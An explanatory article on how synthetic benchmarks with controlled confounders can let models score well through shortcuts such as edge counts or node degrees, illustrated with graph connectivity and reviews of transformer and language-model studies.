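# Synthetic benchmarks with controlled confounders, and what a high score on them shows

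## What a generated benchmark measures, and how other features come to predict the label

A synthetic benchmark tests machine-learning models on questions that a computer program generates, rather than on photographs, medical records or exam papers. The program, called the *generator*, samples an input at random and computes the correct answer, called the *label*. For example, the input might be a scene of coloured blocks and the label the number of blocks behind the red one. A single rule, the *target function*, determines the correct label for every possible input, and the benchmark is meant to test whether a model has learned that rule.

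A generator can produce as many new questions as researchers want, without human annotators who might mislabel them, and a designer can make the questions harder by changing a number. But every input has properties besides the one that the label records. A *nuisance feature* is a property that the benchmark is not meant to test, such as the size of the network or the wording of the question. If a nuisance feature correlates with the label, a model can score well by using that feature without computing the target function. A decision rule that works this way is a *shortcut*. In *Graph Label Alignment*, Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) note that when a benchmark asks a model to classify networks, a high score may come from the relations inside each network or from label signal that coarse summaries of the data already carry.

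Graphs, or networks, give the simplest example of this difficulty. A graph consists of *nodes* and *edges*, and each edge joins two nodes. The *degree* of a node is the number of edges that meet at it. Two nodes are in the same *connected component* if a path of edges links them, and a graph is connected if it has only one component. The usual way to sample a graph is to fix the number of nodes and then add an edge between each pair with probability $p$, independently of the other pairs.

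Take connectivity as the target function, with label 1 for connected graphs and 0 for the rest. To compute it in general, an algorithm needs something like a search: start at any node, follow edges until no new node turns up, and check whether any node remains unvisited. Counting the edges needs no search. Yet a graph with many edges is usually connected and a graph with few usually isn't, so the count gives a decent guess. (Edge count is a nuisance feature only relative to the question, of course. If the question were "how many edges?", it would be the target function.)

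### The history of the problem

Psychologists encountered shortcuts long before computer scientists did. An investigation showed that the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to understand human language, was reading the faces of the people who questioned him. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had appeared to be distinguishing fine differences of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

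That 2020 paper grouped failures of the neural networks of its day under one name. One of its cases is a classifier that found pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia using that hospital's rate of the disease. The paper's toy example is closer to a generated benchmark. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing once the positions changed. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by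 the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

They define a shortcut by its behaviour, as a rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They add that people mostly can't write down the intended solution to a complex problem, and that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". A generated benchmark has an advantage over a folder of photographs here, because somebody had to write the solution as code for the generator to produce the labels. That code makes it possible to compute exactly how well any given shortcut would do.

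### Two meanings of "confounder"

Many papers call such a feature a *confounder*, but the word has a different meaning in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and exposures. Suppose researchers are studying whether exercise prevents heart disease. Older people exercise less and have more heart disease, so people who exercise more would tend to have less heart disease even if exercise did nothing to prevent it. Age is a confounder here because it is a common cause of both exercise levels and heart disease.

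Even in statistics, "confounder" has been hard to define. Statisticians used to apply the term to any variable that precedes the exposure and is associated with both the exposure and the outcome. In *On the Definition of a Confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this definition fails because controlling for some variables that meet it introduces bias where there was none. They propose instead that a confounder is a member of some minimal set of variables that removes the confounding when controlled for. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) still finds that the term has "diverse and vague meanings" across the literature.

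A simple generator contains no exposure and no outcome. It samples a graph and computes the label from it, and the edge count is also a function of the graph. If anything here is a common cause, it is the graph itself, which the model is supposed to look at. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, reach the same conclusion about pictures of land birds and water birds, which networks tend to classify by the background. A bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to, so they are the confounder in the causal sense, and the background isn't. Steinmann and colleagues recommend using "confounder" only in that sense.

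The advice is sensible, but benchmark designers still use "confounder" for the feature itself, meaning a nuisance feature that predicts the label under the generator's distribution. Whether edge count predicts connectivity, for example, depends on which graphs the generator produces and how often, as well as on the target function.

In the Syn-Ledger benchmark, a system has to find the documents that hold the evidence for an answer. According to *Bad Genius* (2026), each document has five features that should not matter, including its filename, its depth in the directory tree and its rank in search results. In the released version, the evidence documents more often have the favourable values of these features, so a system can find them without reading their contents. A second version keeps the target function but removes the confounders. It has the same questions, answers and underlying records,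 and only the five features change. Each task in this version has two evidence documents and ten distractors. One evidence document and five distractors share one setting of all five features, and the other evidence document and the remaining distractors have the opposite setting. One document in six is evidence under either setting, so the features don't help a system find it.

### How much a nuisance feature gives away

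The strength of a confounder has an exact measure. Suppose the label $y$ is 0 or 1. Fix a set of nuisance features and write $v$ for the values they take on a given input. The best guesser who sees only $v$ will name, for each $v$, whichever label is more common among the inputs with that $v$. The accuracy of this guesser is

$$\sum_v P(v)\,\max\{P(y=1\mid v),\;P(y=0\mid v)\}.$$

This quantity is the *nuisance-only accuracy* of that set of features. (With more than two classes, take the largest of the class probabilities instead of the larger of two.)

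*CENDRe* (2026) includes a dataset of geometric shapes in which a pair of shapes, such as a square and a circle, is meant to be the relevant feature, and a triangle is added to some inputs as a confounder. In one version, the triangle appears in 40% of class 0 and 60% of class 1. If the classes are equally common, half of all inputs contain the triangle. Of those, 60% belong to class 1, and of the inputs without it, 60% belong to class 0. Predicting the class from the triangle alone therefore gives an accuracy of $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. In another version, the triangle appears in half of each class, and the same method is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

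Adding a feature to the set can never lower the nuisance-only accuracy, because it splits each group of inputs into smaller groups, and the guesser can do at least as well on the smaller groups as on the original one. The formula gives the share of the more common label when the set is empty, and 100% when the features describe the entire input, since the target function is itself a function of the input. A nuisance-only accuracy therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing which features are in the set.

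### All the graphs on four nodes

Connectivity on four nodes is small enough to work out completely. Four labelled nodes have six pairs, each pair either has an edge or doesn't, and so there are $2^6 = 64$ graphs. With $p = 1/2$ they are all equally likely. Sorted by number of edges, they look like this:

| Edges | Graphs | Connected | Not connected | Best guess from the edge count | Guess is right for |
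|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | not connected | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | not connected | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 15 | not connected | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 4 | connected | 16 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 | connected | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | connected | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | connected | 1 |
| All | 64 | 38 | 26 | | 60 |

Only the row with three edges contains both connected and disconnected graphs. Connecting four nodes takes at least three edges, and a connected graph with exactly three is a tree. By Cayley's formula, there are $n^{n-2}$ trees on $n$ labelled nodes, which gives 16 here. In the remaining four graphs, the edges form a triangle and the fourth node has none, with one graph for each choice of the node left out.

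So the rule "connected if there are at least three edges" is right on 60 of the 64 graphs, or 93.75%. Always answering "connected" is right on 38, or 59.4%. Someone who saw only a score of 94% might well conclude that the model can tell whether a graph is connected, but a model that only counts edges would score the same. The two models would give different answers only on the four triangle graphs. A test item on which a given shortcut gives the wrong answer is a *conflict item*, and a random test of 100 graphs from this generator would contain about six.

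Choosing a $p$ other than $1/2$ makes the shortcut more accurate. For any $p$, the edge-count rule fails exactly on the triangle graphs, which occur with probability $4p^3(1-p)^3$. This probability is largest at $p = 1/2$, so 93.75% is the lowest accuracy the shortcut can have under this kind of sampling. At $p = 0.3$ its accuracy is 96.3%. A different generator can remove the shortcut's advantage without changing the target function. If the program draws only from the 20 graphs with exactly three edges, the edge count is constant and carries no information. Of those graphs, 80% are connected, so a guesser gets 80% with or without knowing the edge count.

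Whether a graph has an isolated node, meaning one with no edges, predicts connectivity better than edge count does. All 23 graphs with an isolated node are disconnected, and 38 of the other 41 are connected, so this rule classifies 61 of the 64 graphs correctly, or 95.3%. The three exceptions each consist of two separate edges. The two features together classify every graph correctly, because the triangle graphs have an isolated node and the graphs made of two separate edges have too few edges to be connected. A model could therefore score 100% on four-node graphs without searching for a path. These two features are not enough for larger graphs. For example, a path through five nodes and a triangle beside a separate edge both have four edges, no isolated node, and the same list of degrees, but only the path is connected.

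### Where the correlation comes from

Part of the correlation comes from the target function itself. Adding an edge to a connected graph can never disconnect it. If you draw a graph at random from all those with $m$ edges and add one of its missing edges at random, the result is a random draw from the graphs with $m+1$ edges. Since every connected graph stays connected, the share of connected graphs never falls as $m$ grows. On four nodes, the shares for zero to six edges are 0, 0, 0, 80%, 100%, 100% and 100%. Any sampler that treats graphs with the same number of edges alike will show this pattern, unless it avoids the range where the share changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found that logic puzzles have the same property with respect to their number of rules. The vertex counts of triangulated surfaces also give information about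 the label, and Schmidt, Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *No Triangulation Without Representation*, suspect that models learn combinatorial artifacts instead of topology.

The implication holds for natural ways of sampling, but not for all. A connected graph on ten nodes can have as few as nine edges, while a disconnected one can have as many as 36, if nine of the nodes are all joined to each other and the tenth has no edges. A designer can therefore produce a benchmark in which the disconnected graphs have more edges than the connected ones, but has to do so deliberately.

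Most deliberate effort goes into balancing the labels, which creates confounders as a by-product. With ten nodes and $p = 1/2$, about 98% of graphs are connected. A benchmark with 98% of one label is nearly useless, so the designer needs more disconnected graphs. The quickest way to get them is to generate each class separately, for example connected graphs with $p = 0.5$ and disconnected ones with $p = 0.1$. This balances the labels, but $p = 0.5$ gives 22.5 edges on average and $p = 0.1$ gives 4.5, so a cut-off at around a dozen edges classifies more than 99% of the graphs correctly.

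In *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, Karn and Jensen (2025) examined whether graph neural networks (GNNs) gain anything from the pattern of retweets and replies around a news story. A GNN computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. As a control, Karn and Jensen generated two classes of graphs with very different recipes. Class 0 consists of dense cliques, in which nodes have edges to nearly all other nodes. Class 1 consists of stars, in which a hub has an edge to every other node and there are no other edges. Each node also has 32 numbers as its features. These numbers identify the class in one condition, identify it with 20% corruption in another, and are pure noise in a third.

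With informative features, every model came close to perfect accuracy, including a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network that averaged the node features and did not use the edges. With noise for features, the perceptron stayed at chance and the GNNs did much better. Shuffling the informative features across the dataset also reduced the perceptron to chance, while the GNNs still did fairly well. Karn and Jensen take this as confirmation that GNNs can learn representations based on the graph's topology when the features are uninformative.

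The GNNs certainly learned something from the edges, since nothing else in the data could predict the label, but it is much less clear what they learned. A clique on ten nodes has 45 edges and a star on ten nodes has nine. Edge count could mislead if the sizes varied a lot, but average degree would still separate the two classes. It is $2(n-1)/n$ in a star, which stays below 2 however large the star is, and $n-1$ in a full clique. The minor variation in size and connectivity that Karn and Jensen added would hardly blur this difference. A GNN could pick up average degree without representing a hub or a clique. When a node averages random noise over nine neighbours, the result has a smaller spread than when it averages over one, and later layers can detect the difference. Whether the trained networks did this is an open question. The perceptron can't settle it, because it lacks access to both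 the density and the shape of the graph. The informative comparison would be a classifier that receives only the number of nodes and the number of edges.

Cliques and stars are good enough for Karn and Jensen's purpose, which was to show that GNNs help when the edges carry signal and the features don't. They also noticed the same sort of feature in real data. When they shuffled the node features of GossipCop, a dataset of 5,464 graphs of celebrity news spreading on Twitter, two of the GNNs kept an accuracy of around 80% while two others fell to chance. Karn and Jensen suspect that the first two relied on the size or density of the graphs, which correlate with the label, although they also consider that the shuffled features may still have carried some signal.

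When each class has its own recipe, the program picks the class first and then builds a graph to match, rather than the other way round. The choice of class is then a common cause of the graph's shape and density, so the causal picture applies. The designer can also control how much the structure reveals about the class. Akula and colleagues use three classes, each with its own recipe. A graph comes from its class's recipe with probability $s$, and otherwise from one recipe that all classes share. At $s = 0$ the graph's structure carries no information about the class, and at $s = 1$ it carries as much as the recipes allow. Akula and colleagues match the expected number of nodes across classes, which removes one unintended clue to the class, but deliberately leave the other structural differences in place.

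Templates introduce another kind of correlation. A benchmark for language models needs its inputs in words, so the generator usually fills in the blanks of a few fixed sentences, and each sentence has its own distribution of answers. Suppose a benchmark has two questions about each of the 64 four-node graphs: "Is the graph connected?" and "Does some node have no edges?" The answer to the first is yes for 38 graphs, and the answer to the second is yes for 23. Always answering "no" is right on 52.3% of the 128 items. A model that sees only the question can answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, and get 79 items right, or 61.7%. The gap grows quickly with more lopsided questions. VSI-Bench, a set of templated questions about videos of indoor spaces, has skewed answers of this sort.

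The order in which a template lists things can also give away the answer. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) studies a task in which several arms of equal length radiate from a start node. The model receives a list of edges and a target node at the end of one arm, and has to write out that arm from the start. The hard part is choosing the first node, which should require tracing the arm back from the target. In the standard form, the edges are listed in random order. An earlier variant shuffled the arms but kept the edges within each arm in order. Frydenlund points out that this variant has a trivial solution, because the correct first node always appears a fixed number of places before the target in the list. The graphs and correct answers are the same in both versions, so the shortcut comes only from the order in which the edges are listed.

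A generator may also discard inputs. *scShapeBench* (2026) is a benchmark for recovering the shape of a cloud of data points. Its generator samples a number of components, picks a topology for each (a tree, a single cycle, several cycles and so on), then tries to place the result in a space of two to five dimensions, allowing up to 100 failed attempts per sample. If attempts fail more often for some topologies than for others, or for large graphs with several cycles than for small ones, the accepted inputs have associations that the designer never wrote into the sampling probabilities. The program saves the requested settings along with the realised geometry, so users can look for such differences.

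A filter that looks harmless can make edge count a perfect predictor of connectedness, as the four-node graphs show. Suppose the program rejects every graph that contains a node without edges, perhaps because the designer thinks such nodes look like errors. Of the 64 graphs, 41 remain, 38 connected and three disconnected. The three disconnected graphs each consist of two separate edges, while every connected graph has at least three edges. The filter has removed all the triangle graphs, which were the only conflict items, so the accuracy of the edge-count rule rises from 93.75% to 100%. Rejecting graphs is a simple form of selection, and Steinmann and colleagues trace all correlations that arise in the collection of a dataset to some form of selection bias.

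Small samples also produce correlations that the generator's distribution doesn't contain. If 20 training items have a thousand irrelevant yes-or-no properties, each set by a coin flip, about six of those properties will agree with the label on 16 or more of the items by chance. In Frydenlund's task, the possible inputs vastly outnumber any training set. A graph with two arms of five nodes, counting the shared start node in both, and 100 available node names has about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ combinations of graph and target. He reports that the limited samples in the original experiments led to spurious correlations and overfitting. He instead generates new samples throughout training and uses only as many names as the graph has nodes, which reduces the same case to 725,760 combinations.

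Chance also inflates estimates of nuisance-only accuracy. If the features are so fine-grained that no two items in a sample share the same values, every group in the formula has one member, and the estimate is 100% whatever the true accuracy is. As with any overfitting, the remedy is to learn the best guesses on one sample and score them on another. A fresh test set exposes a model that has learned chance correlations in its training sample, because those correlations don't recur. It doesn't expose a model that relies on correlations from edge counts that differ by class, skewed templates or a filter, because the fresh items come from the same generator and have the same correlations.

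## Why models learn the shortcut: the case of graph connectivity

Researchers have to test a model on inputs from a different generator to find out whether it has learned more than the correlations in its training generator. Ye, Fu and colleagues did this with small transformers in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2026), and also worked out mathematically why training produced the rule the models learned. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every position of the input with a weighted sum of the others.

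The networks received random graphs on 20 nodes with an edge probability of 0.08 and had to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path links them. A graph counted as correct only if the network got every pair right, a measure called exact match. Each two-layer network trained on a billion graphs and saw each one once. There are more than $10^{57}$ possible graphs on 20 nodes, so the networks could not have memorised the answers.

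Exact match was almost perfect on new graphs from the same generator. Ye and colleagues then tried two other kinds of graph, one made of two separate ten-node chains and the other of two separate ten-node cliques. Exact match fell to nearly zero on both. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

Exact match is a strict measure. A 20-node graph has 190 pairs, and a network that got each pair right 99% of the time, independently, would have an exact match of only 15%. The network may therefore have gotten many pairs right even on the graphs where its score was near zero. Its near-perfect score on random graphs means that it made hardly any mistakes there.

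### How degree predicts connection

With 19 possible neighbours and an edge probability of 0.08, a node has 1.52 edges on average. When the average degree is above 1, a large random graph usually has one big component, called the giant component, and many small ones. Here, about four of the 20 nodes have no edges. Most connected pairs lie inside the giant component, so whether two nodes are connected depends mainly on whether both belong to it.

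The following estimate of the giant component's size is exact in the limit of very large graphs but only rough for 20 nodes. A node lies outside the giant component if none of its neighbours connects it to that component. If $u$ is the probability of lying outside and $c$ is the average degree, then $u = e^{-c(1-u)}$. For $c = 1.52$ the solution is $u \approx 0.405$, so about 59.5% of nodes are in the giant component. For a node with $d$ edges, the probability that none of them connects it to the giant component is $0.405^d$, so the node belongs to the component with probability $1 - 0.405^d$.

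| Degree | Probability of being in the giant component | Probability that two such nodes both are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.836 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.934 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.95 |

(The last column treats the two nodes as independent, and leaves out pairs that are connected inside a small component.)

Degree is a strong confounder, but it can't account for the whole score. A rule that used only degrees would give the same answer for every pair of degree-1 nodes and be wrong on about a third of those pairs, so it would fail to get an exact match on most graphs. The networks must also have learned something about paths.

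In the two chains, all 16 interior nodes have degree 2, so no rule based only on the degrees of two nodes can distinguish the 56 pairs that share a chain from the 64 that don't. Degrees also can't distinguish one long cycle from two short ones. In the two cliques, every node has degree 9, and a node with that degree in a random graph would almost certainly belong to the giant component. Random graphs rarely have two large components, so the training data contained few pairs of high-degree nodes with no path between them.

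### How far a given number of layers can reach

Ye and colleagues show that two layers are enough to compute connectivity, so a lack of layers does not explain the shortcut. They use a simplified model, the *disentangled transformer*, in which each layer appends its result to the earlier ones instead of adding it to them, so one can follow the computation by hand.

The adjacency matrix $A$ of a graph has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ have an edge, and a 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues also put 1s on the diagonal, as if each node had an edge to itself. The entry of $A^k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is then the number of $k$-step walks from $i$ to $j$, where a step may stay in place. Two nodes are connected exactly when some power of $A$ has a positive entry for them.

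The input to the first layer is $h = [I, A]$, the identity matrix next to the adjacency matrix. The layer computes $\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h W h^\top)\,h$, where $W$ holds the learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $W$ is the identity matrix, then, apart from the factor $1/n$, the result is

$$h h^\top h = (I + A^2)\,[I, A] = [\,I + A^2,\; A + A^3\,].$$

The output layer adds up all the blocks, so a pair's final score is positive exactly when a walk of at most three steps links the two nodes. On a chain of five nodes, this one-layer model connects the first node to the fourth but not to the fifth. A second layer does the same to the powers it receives, which takes the highest power from $A^3$ to $A^9$. With $L$ layers the model is right on every graph whose diameter is at most $3^L$. (The diameter here is the greatest distance between two nodes in the same component,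 where distance means the number of edges on the shortest path.)

Ye and colleagues also prove that no choice of non-negative weights lets the model handle every graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. They call $3^L$ the model's *capacity*. Trained models matched the prediction, even though training didn't force the weights to be non-negative. A two-layer model on 24-node graphs was at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 edges apart, and a three-layer model on 64-node graphs was as accurate up to 27 edges. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same limit of 9.

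The ends of a ten-node chain are 9 edges apart, a distance two layers can handle. A two-layer model with the right weights can therefore pass the two-chain test, but training on random graphs didn't produce those weights.

### Two components of the weights

Node labels are arbitrary, so renaming the nodes should rename the answers in the same way and change nothing else. The weight matrix $W$ consists of square blocks with one row and one column per node, and Ye and colleagues show that this symmetry requires each block to be a combination of the identity matrix $I$ and the all-ones matrix $J$. Models they trained without this restriction came close to satisfying it anyway.

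The $I$ part, used in the calculation above, combines information only along edges and computes powers of $A$. Ye and colleagues call it the algorithmic channel.

The $J$ part, or heuristic channel, mixes information from all nodes regardless of the edges between them. If $J$ replaces $W$ between two copies of $A$, the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ in the product $AJA$ is $d_i d_j$, where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, counting its self-loop. Two nodes with many edges therefore get a high score whether or not a path links them. In the two-clique graph, every pair of nodes gets $10 \times 10 = 100$, whether or not they are in the same clique.

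### How the training graphs decide

Training changes both parts of the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. In the theory, a pair with score $z$ has a predicted probability of connection $\phi = 1 - e^{-\alpha z}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Raising the score of an unconnected pair increases the loss at the rate $\alpha$. Raising the score of a connected pair reduces the loss at the rate $\alpha(1-\phi)/\phi$, which falls as $\phi$ rises, from $9\alpha$ at $\phi = 0.1$ to about $0.01\alpha$ at $\phi = 0.99$.

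At the start, nearly all connected pairs have low scores, and both channels grow because both raise those scores. In a one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the model is confident about the easy pairs, and they have little further effect on the weights. Unconnected pairs still affect the weights at the full rate. Only the heuristic channel gives them a positive score, so training now shrinks that channel. Ye and colleagues prove that if unconnected pairs push the heuristic weights down more than connected pairs push them up, those weights end at exactly zero.

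Connected pairs more than $3^L$ edges apart upset this balance. The algorithmic channel gives them a score of zero whatever its weights are, so it can't make the model confident that they are connected. Their gradients therefore stay large, and only the heuristic channel can respond to them. If enough of the training graphs contain such pairs, the model keeps the heuristic.

A model can learn the shortcut even when only a minority of its training graphs exceed its capacity. A 20-node graph exceeds the capacity of two layers only if it contains a shortest path of ten edges. At an edge probability of 0.08, the expected number of these paths per graph is below 0.18, so fewer than 18% of the graphs exceed that capacity. But a connected pair to which the model assigns a 1% probability of connection counts 99 times as much as an unconnected pair in the loss calculation. This ratio doesn't account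 for how strongly each score responds to the model's weights.

### Training only on graphs within capacity

The theory suggests leaving graphs beyond capacity out of the training data as a remedy. In the one-layer model, whose capacity is 3, this raised the algorithmic channel's share of the squared size of the weights to nearly 100%. Ordinary two-layer transformers failed on the two-chain graphs after unrestricted training but solved them when trained only on graphs of diameter at most 9. The restricted training also improved their results on the two cliques.

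The diameter cut-off can be too low or too high. One-layer models trained on graphs of diameter at most 2 solved test chains up to that length but not longer ones, and models trained on diameters up to 4 did badly on both the short and the longer chains. The training set can still include a few graphs beyond the model's capacity. When Ye and colleagues mixed such graphs back in, the one-layer model still classified the chains perfectly as long as the algorithmic channel accounted for more than roughly 90% of the weights' squared size.

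The failure of the deeper networks is harder to explain this way. Connected nodes in a 20-node graph are at most 19 edges apart, and three layers should handle distances up to 27. If the $3^L$ rule holds for ordinary transformers of that depth, no training graph was beyond their capacity, and training should have eliminated the heuristic. Yet adding layers didn't help on the chains and cliques. Ye and colleagues point to the models trained on diameters of at most 2 and argue that training also needs graphs *at* capacity, because transformers generalise poorly to paths longer than those they have seen. That may well be right, but it would mean that the deep networks failed because their training lacked long paths, and the degree heuristic would no longer be needed to explain the failure.

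The proofs also cover only the simplified model with non-negative weights and the symmetry described above. The networks receive the graph as a matrix and answer in one pass. Ye and colleagues deliberately leave out chain of thought, in which a language model writes down intermediate steps before it answers. These steps let a fixed-depth network compute more than it can in one pass, so the capacity limit doesn't apply to models that use chain of thought.

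### Chains and cliques for prompted language models

Language models pretrained on large amounts of text can answer graph questions without training on the benchmark's graphs. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLGraph, a benchmark that describes random graphs in words. Half of its connectivity questions are about connected pairs of nodes and half are about unconnected pairs. Nodes with a high degree appear more often in the list of edges and are also more likely to be connected, so Wang, Feng and colleagues suspected that models might just count mentions.

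Two special sets of 120 questions each test this. In the chain set, each component is a chain and the question concerns its two ends. Both ends have degree 1, and the correct answer is always yes. In the clique set, the question concerns two nodes from different dense groups. Both nodes have many edges, and the correct answer is always no. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. The last column is the average of the two special sets.

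| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chain | Clique | Chain and clique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.7 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 56.3 |
| With solved examples | 83.3 | 45.0 | 73.3 | 59.2 |
| With examples that show reasoning | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| Instruction to reason, no examples | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 | 72.5 |
| Several reasoned answers combined | 82.7 | 44.2 | 83.3 | 63.8 |

Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that the model relied on spurious correlations, and its average scores across chains and cliques support this for four of the five prompts. The correct answer is always "yes" for chains and "no" for cliques, so a model that leans towards "yes" does better on chains and worse on cliques. A model that answered at random with any fixed leaning would average 50%. The fourth prompt is the exception, because the model's average on these special sets is higher than its accuracy on ordinary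 graphs. That prompt seems to have made the model lean towards one answer.

The evidence that the model counts mentions in particular is weaker. A model that did so would answer "no" on chains and "yes" on cliques, and be wrong on both. When given examples that showed reasoning, the model did as well on cliques as on ordinary graphs and failed only on chains. The ends of a chain have low degrees, but they are also as far apart as two nodes in the component can be. A model that starts to follow the path, stops too early and answers "no" would get the same results.

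### Newer models and longer paths

Later models have nearly solved NLGraph's ordinary connectivity questions. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reran the hard subset, which has graphs of 26 to 35 nodes, and required a full path instead of a yes or no. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek's R1 96%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which lack this training, scored 75% and 79%. The best result in 2023, when models only had to answer yes or no, was 83%.

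Asking for the path is a simple way to block the degree shortcut, since knowing that two nodes are probably connected isn't enough to find the nodes between them. But finding a path in these graphs takes very little search. Rameshkumar and colleagues measure difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of rounds of breadth-first search (visiting all neighbours, then all their neighbours, and so on) needed before the correct first step is clear. NLGraph's hard graphs have so many edges that their average lookahead is at most about 1.8.

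They therefore generated graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, in which the start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 outgoing edges. All of the models they tested, including the full o3 on small subsets, did well up to a point, and then their accuracy dropped abruptly. Accuracy also fell sharply with depth on single chains up to 1,536 deep. A degree shortcut can't explain that drop, because a chain has no branches to choose between and following it takes only repeated lookups.

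Tran and Saparov (2026) come closer to repeating the yes-or-no test with current models in *GraphNIAH*. They sample parts of the real citation network among recent scientific papers and ask whether a chain of citations links one paper to another. Each graph has two components, sampled independently by the same procedure. The target is in the source's component in "yes" items and in the other component in "no" items. Both components are trees with false trails as long as the true path, so a search from either end can go wrong.

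The degrees of the two papers therefore carry no information about the answer. When the path had 16 or 32 papers, the two GPT-5.6 models and three Qwen3.5 models did no better than random guessing and mostly answered "no". (Tran and Saparov don't report this for the three Gemini models in the study.) More reasoning effort didn't reliably change accuracy. Tran and Saparov infer that the models often stop searching before they reach the answer, which is also the better explanation for the old model's results on NLGraph's chains. Neither study reruns the clique set, so it's unclear whether current models would make the opposite mistake of treating two dense groups as connected.

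### Shortcuts in finding a path

Models can also replace search with a shortcut that doesn't rely on degree. In the star-shaped graphs of Frydenlund, where the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given target, the shortcut comes from how language models are trained. At each position, the model sees the correct text so far and predicts the next token, which is called *teacher forcing*. Once the input includes the first node of the correct arm, the model can find each later node with one lookup in the list of edges. Researchers call this the Clever Hans cheat.

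Therefore, only the prediction of the first node after the start rewards the model for learning to search. Suppose there are twelve arms and the answer has five nodes. Under teacher forcing, a model that guesses the arm and looks up the rest gets an average of 4.08 of the five nodes right, or 82%. When it has to write the answer by itself, it finds the right arm one time in twelve.

Earlier researchers had taken this failure as evidence that next-token prediction is unsuited to planning. Frydenlund finds that small changes to the training make the task learnable for the same kind of model, at least on small graphs. Hiding some of the correct earlier nodes during training helps, as does varying the length of the arms or choosing the target from anywhere along the arm instead of always from its end. The last two changes leave the shortcut fully available. On his account, the successful changes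 all give the model easier versions of the same search to learn from, such as tracing back two edges before it has to trace back six.

Frydenlund writes that shortcuts are "probably the symptom, not the illness", and one of his failed attempts supports this. He had models first list each arm as a pair of its first and last nodes. The models learned to name the right set of nodes and to sort them, but couldn't match the two ends of an arm, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. This step didn't require choosing between arms, so the difficulty was in following the edges. None of the remedies scaled well to more or longer arms.

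In *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), models learn a single graph from example paths. Each example names a source and a target, then lists a path between them. The ideal rule at each step is to move to an adjacent node from which the target can be reached. *ALPINE* proves that a one-layer transformer can store both adjacency and reachability and follow this rule almost without error.

The model learns less than that from training. In a simplified model, one set of weights scores each possible next node based on the current node, and another scores it based on the target. The gradient for each weight is the number of times the model predicts a pair of nodes minus the number of times that pair occurs in the data. If a node never appears as a next step on a path to a given target, the count in the data is zero, and training keeps lowering the weight for that pair.

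The shortcut is to memorize which nodes have appeared on paths to which targets. Suppose the training data contain a path from $a$ through $b$ to $c$, and another from $c$ through $d$ to $e$. Together they imply that $b$ leads to $e$. But if no training path to $e$ passes through $b$, the model learns to give $b$ a lower score when the target is $e$. Full-sized transformers trained on such data were generally accurate, but their accuracy dropped significantly when the source and target were connected only by joining segments of different training paths. The shortcut does well on a random split of source and target pairs because many test pairs overlap with training paths.

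### Surface features of brain graphs

Language models can also rely on other cues in real data, such as the names of nodes. In *Surface Cues Over Structure*, Roy and Saifuddin (2026) tested six models on graphs of brain activity from 768 people, 280 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 488 without. Each graph has 116 brain regions as nodes and 667 edges, which join regions whose activity rises and falls together. The models had to classify each person as having ADHD or not. Roy and Saifuddin kept the edges fixed and varied whether the prompt included the regions' names, and whether it gave the strength of each edge as a raw correlation or relative to the other people in the study.

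Changing the number format switched Llama 3.1 8B from mostly predicting no ADHD to mostly predicting ADHD, without making it any better at the task. With raw values and no region names, it correctly identified 19% of the people with ADHD and 83% of those without. With relative values, it identified 93% and 5%. The average of the two rates was 51% with raw values and 49% with relative values. Qwen2.5 reached 63% accuracy with raw values and region names by predicting that nobody had ADHD. Region names also changed the predictions, but in different directions for different models.

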